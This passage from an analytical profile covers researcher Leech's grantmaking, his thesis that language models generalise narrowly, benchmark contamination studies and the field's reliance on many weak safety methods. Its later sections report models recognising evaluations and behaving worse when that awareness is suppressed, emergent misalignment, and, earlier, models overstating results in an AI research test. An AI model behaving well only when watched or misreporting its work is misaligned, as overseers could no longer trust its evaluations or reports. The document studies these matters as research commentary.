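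The work has taken much longer than four months. About eight months after the grant, Grietzer reported that he had refined the theory and had decision theorists look for holes in it, but that other commitments were getting in the way. In the second half of 2026 he wrote that experiments with Joel Lehman, a machine-learning researcher, were in progress. Leech's grant was meant to make the idea testable, and the experiments will show whether it now is. Grietzer has set out the theory in *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient on whether forms of agency like these are "natural", which for him includes being stable, easy to learn and possible to aim at in training.

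### The film

"Gradual disempowerment" is the idea that people could lose control of their future without an AI uprising, by handing AI more and more decisions in culture, the economy and politics. In *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, Salaba asked for $100,000 to $200,000 to prepare a film about it, possibly mixing AI-generated drama with documentary. The money would pay for a draft script, a test video and plans for production and publicity by the end of 2025. Making the film would cost another $2 million, and distributing it would cost $3 million to $5 million. Release was planned for the third quarter of 2026.

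Leech supported it because Salaba's team were "actual filmmakers" who made some of the only AI art he admired. He had worked with Salaba and could confirm that the method was more than ten times cheaper than traditional production. He trusted Salaba not to make the film manipulative, and expected him to consult the researchers who had developed the idea. He thought screenings within a year would be "crazy fast" and major distribution was "a whole other question". He also thought contracts would probably cause delays and other films might cover the subject first.

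Leech did not explain how a film would make gradual disempowerment less likely. The $10,000 grant to Grietzer came with a paragraph on what would have happened without it, but the $97,480 grant to the film did not. Without that grant, the film would probably have gone largely unfunded, since Chen gave $2,500 and one other donor gave $20. Chen had expected other people on Manifund to be keen, and had noted that the proposal covered only an initial demonstration of an expensive project.

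One of Leech's two payments was for $85,000, all that remained of his original $100,000 after his earlier grants and his pledge to Apart. He wrote that he was "tapped out", and later made up the rest of the $100,000 minimum himself. So he put 85% of his first budget into one project on his own judgement. The amount was just below the size at which Chen had thought a vote made sense. By early 2026 Salaba had posted no progress report on the project's page, although the development package was already due.

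Leech disclosed that he had worked with Salaba on the Dwarkesh Podcast and that Grietzer had worked on several projects at Arb. These two former colleagues received 64% of the money he is known to have regranted. He did not mention that Jan Kulveit, the film's adviser, had started ALERT with him. Leech's disclosures are prompt and easy to find, but readers have to judge the grants for themselves, and he gave them little information for judging the film grant.

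### Money for 2026

Leech's budget grew during the programme. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program*, a copy of Manifund's own page from March 2026, puts it at $150,000. He had spent nearly all of that by then, so he must have received more before making about $20,000 in grants in May.

Leech has no confirmed budget for the 2026 programme. If Manifund raises $2 million, it would like to give $50,000 to each person on a list that includes him, but not everyone on the list has agreed to take part. Manifund says it is happy with its past regrantors and describes Leech as having funded PIBBSS, Apart Research and "many small, speculative projects". That description leaves out his regrant for the film, which was larger than all his other listed regrants combined.

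In the summer of 2026 he also began recommending grants funded by someone else, through grantmaking.ai. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a public database of AI safety projects and a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000, arguing that billions of dollars were coming into a field with too few grantmakers. According to *Find funding fast*, the organisers recruited Leech and two other Manifund regrantors as the first reviewers, and Manifund helps with the payments. Two of his recommendations on Manifund were much closer to his stated interests than the film was. One went to a first-year Oxford student who had built statistical tools for studying arms trafficking and wanted six months to learn alignment research. The student planned to check whether published safety tests are large enough to detect the dangers they are said to rule out. The other was for a study of what makes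 a model's written reasoning a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

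## Leech's view that language models generalise narrowly

A language model generalises when it solves problems unlike those in its training data. A higher test score doesn't prove that it has generalised. Suppose a company's new model beats the old one on a programming test. The training data may have included the test questions or near copies of them (contamination). The company may have trained the model heavily on the kind of problem in the test, without improving it on other kinds. It may have trained the model on a few programming jobs that customers pay for, which makes it more useful, but only for those jobs. Or the model may have become better at solving problems in general. Outsiders rarely see enough of the training data to tell which of these happened.

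In December 2025 Leech published *AI in 2025*, the editorial for that year's shallow review. He argued that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". Companies had improved the abilities they trained for, such as coding and reading images, but had not hugely improved the rest. Leech thought this looked as if training was bringing more tasks in-distribution (making them resemble the training material) without producing models that generalise very far. He guessed, with low confidence, that general capability, hidden contamination, tuning to benchmarks and training on narrow tasks each accounted for a quarter of apparent progress.

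Leech gave no calculation for the split, and the four equal shares suggest that he couldn't tell which were larger. His estimate still implies that about half of the progress was worth having, since training on narrow tasks gives customers something they can use.

### The case for and against in 2025

Part of Leech's argument is about how companies train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much computation as Llama 3 405B, but smaller models with better training after pretraining soon overtook it. Leech blamed this on the cost of running such large models and did not think pretraining had stopped working. Companies turned to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the model's answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Leech thought it was still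 unclear, after two years of trying, whether the gains carry over to tasks that no program can check. In the comments, he guessed that less than 10% of the gains do.

He applied the same reasoning to mathematics. Models had begun to help with research, but he thought that people had nearly always steered them and that their results were new implications of existing facts and techniques. He added that most human results in mathematics are probably like that too.

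Leech also reported evidence against his view, from the three measures he distrusted least:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 39 benchmarks and weights them by difficulty.
- ADeLe works out which abilities a test demands and gives each model a profile across 18 of them.
- HCAST is a set of software tasks that the evaluator METR uses to estimate time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was then doubling about every seven months.

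Taken together, they show progress in 2025 at least equal to that of any earlier period. Leech was not convinced, because companies are under intense pressure to raise scores like these. That objection doesn't apply to ADeLe, which he thought nobody had gamed because hardly anyone knew about it. But the ADeLe results also partly supported his doubts. Growth in the scores seemed to have slowed since OpenAI's o1, and 11% of the abilities ADeLe measures were worse in o3 than in the model before it, the first such declines in his table.

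### Testing for hidden duplicates

Leech has helped to test one part of the split, contamination. He supplied the research question for *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) and wrote its abstract and limitations. The team, mostly from Arb, looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that pose either the same problem as a test question in different words or a broader problem with the same solution. For example, one question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the model Olmo 3 contain a differently written function that does the same thing.

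The team searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. Software found the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were duplicates. Every MBPP question had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. Companies usually filter their data by matching strings of text, and no single filter the team tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a paper on a search tool for very large text collections, also lists 36 cases of suspected contamination that only inexact matching had flagged.

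Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half the questions in three tests. For each test, they measured its accuracy on the seen half, the unseen half, and a related test. They call the generalisation shallow if accuracy improves on both halves but not on the related test. The table shows, for each test, the kind of duplicate that most improved accuracy on the seen half.

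| Test | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Only MuSR shows the full pattern, and its related test is a poor one. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, when random guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Scores on ZebraLogic barely changed, and its related test covers science. MBPP's related test was the best match, because it also covers programming, and the gains carried over to it by almost 12 points. The experiments are good evidence that duplicates inflate scores on questions the model has never seen, but much weaker evidence that what the model learns is shallow.

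A further experiment mixed duplicates of MuSR questions into ordinary training data at a more realistic rate. The team based the rate on MBPP, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to a question were true duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training items. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than the same models trained without duplicates. The rate is realistic for each question, but with 125 questions, duplicates of questions from a single test made up 5% of the training data. That share is plausible for common programming exercises but less so for MuSR, for which the team found no natural duplicates.

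Leech was already collecting ways that test results can mislead before this study. *Questionable practices in machine learning*, a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues and lists among his main publications, describes more than forty practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a reported result. Most of them concern tests of language models on public benchmarks. Contamination is one group, and others involve choosing a favourable comparison or leaving out details that a reader would need to check the claim.

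In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object that most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, which they think steers companies towards replacing people. They want researchers to measure how much better a person does with the AI's help. They would keep solo tests for cheap screening, use simulated users while a product is changing quickly, and test with real people before release. As a first trial, they suggest having programmers fix real bugs in open-source software, alone or with an AI, and then testing them without help to see whether they have learned anything.

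Kulveit and colleagues have not run that trial, and their claims about how much benchmarks steer the industry go beyond their evidence. But the proposal fits Leech's thesis. If models generalise narrowly, much of their value depends on a person noticing when a task is beyond the model, and testing the model alone leaves that person out.

### Objections and the events of 2026

Programmers objected to the editorial straight away. One commented that it "dramatically understates" the change, because a year earlier he had written code himself and now he mostly wrote prompts and tried out the results. Leech agreed, but said he had already treated coding as the exception. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who dated the real change to that same December and wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically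 work since".

Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's Claude was getting better at Pokémon, apparently without training on it. Leech said he assumed that companies optimise for any benchmark people talk about, but that an explicit denial would shift his view. The reader found such a denial on the official video stream, and Leech accepted it. A footnote in the editorial gives Pokémon as a possible counterexample.

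The AI proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Leech's view. In one run without human help, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof of a 1966 conjecture by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Mathematicians had approached such problems through probability since 1935, but the model used a classical function from number theory instead. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, compared the proof to a new opening in chess. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

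Leech's remark that people nearly always steer the models is therefore out of date. His other claim, that the results are new implications of existing techniques, could still be true of the Erdős proof, because the function was well known. But he never said what a proof would need to contain to fall outside the training distribution, and a limit that allows results like these is a weak one. He partly anticipated this problem, since the open questions at the end of the editorial include how much new knowledge can come from combining what people already know.

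METR's newer figures are limited evidence against Leech's view, because they come largely from software tasks with checkable answers, where he would expect fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly half the doubling time Leech had quoted. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that varying the assumptions changed the doubling time by at most 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

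Tasks whose answers are hard to verify are a better test of Leech's view. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gains are not confined to code. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI reports a clear acceleration since the first reasoning models in 2024 but warns that it may not extend to hard-to-verify tasks.

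The result most favourable to Leech came in October. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. This looks like the failure Leech would predict. But the test used a single technique and set a severe standard, because it compared the models' ideas with one that had already worked. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably fall short of it too.

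Other results from Epoch AI, the research group behind that study, suggest that models generalise more broadly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the group's own work, including graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average. In July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, has since found three models that improve substantially over ten games. Getting better at an unfamiliar game by playing it is close to what people usually mean by generalising, provided that the companies had not trained the models for that game.

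Narrow generalisation may also matter less than Leech's readers would assume. He had suggested that the race between companies could narrow to automating AI research, in which case most users would notice little improvement except in coding. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that possibility at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, models that are good mainly at code and experiments can already speed up AI research.

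Leech does not appear to have withdrawn the thesis. His CV from the middle of 2026 calls the duplicates paper "LLMs generalise shallowly", a broader claim than its published title. He is more careful in the paper itself, where he writes that benchmark gains are confounded and so partly shallow, "not that they are illusory", and worries that people will read the work as a debunking and become complacent. He also concedes that if companies can bring all common tasks in-distribution, it may not matter much in practice how well models handle the rest. This is a retreat from "not proportionally more useful", though he made it before the autumn results and has not said publicly what he thinks of them.

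### Safety by many weak methods

In the 2023 review, Leech and Stag predicted that the field would "throw together a dozen things" that worked on weaker systems, and hope for the best. They expected a mixture of training on human feedback, edits to models' internals, careful selection of data and AI-assisted supervision, with no unifying theory. Two years later, Leech thought this had happened. He wrote that the world's actual strategy was iterative alignment, backed up by filters and monitors that everyone admits are individually weak.

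His main objection was that companies don't disclose the full set of defences. Three defences that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one attack in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if they all failed on the same attacks. Outside researchers mostly test methods one at a time, so they can't tell whether the defences fail on the same attacks.

Leech also worried that models recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was in an evaluation 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour in artificial traps rose from zero to between 1% and 9%, so some of the good behaviour had depended on the model recognising the test. Leech noted that the altered model still behaved better than its predecessors. He also took some comfort in researchers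 finding misbehaviour when they look for it, because they would find none if a model hid it well.

He was more hopeful about "emergent misalignment", in which a model can begin to behave badly in many unrelated ways after a few thousand steps of training on narrow material, some of it harmless in itself. Leech considered this another security hole but, on balance, good news. If a model has learned that bad traits go together, training against one may weaken the others. He gave a possible example in which training a model to be honest about silly errors also made it more honest about hidden objectives.

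This is in tension with his main thesis, because a small amount of narrow training changes behaviour very broadly. Leech wrote that he would have named the effect "misalignment generalisation". Perhaps character generalises more easily than skill. A model has read about many villains and can start to act like one without learning anything new, but it can't design a good experiment by taking on the character of a scientist. Leech did not offer this explanation, but he said he was no longer sure that training a model's character mattered less than aligning it.

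Later evidence supports his description of the strategy and suggests that it works better than his tone implied. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise further training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents carried out iterative alignment without people: they proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked its scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and the improvements held up on a new benchmark, in long simulated conversations and on larger models.

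That is some evidence that good behaviour spreads beyond the exact material used to teach it. It is not evidence that fixing one fault fixes the others, since the agents worked on one fault at a time. It also does not resolve the worry about test recognition, because Chen and colleagues measured every improvement with another test.
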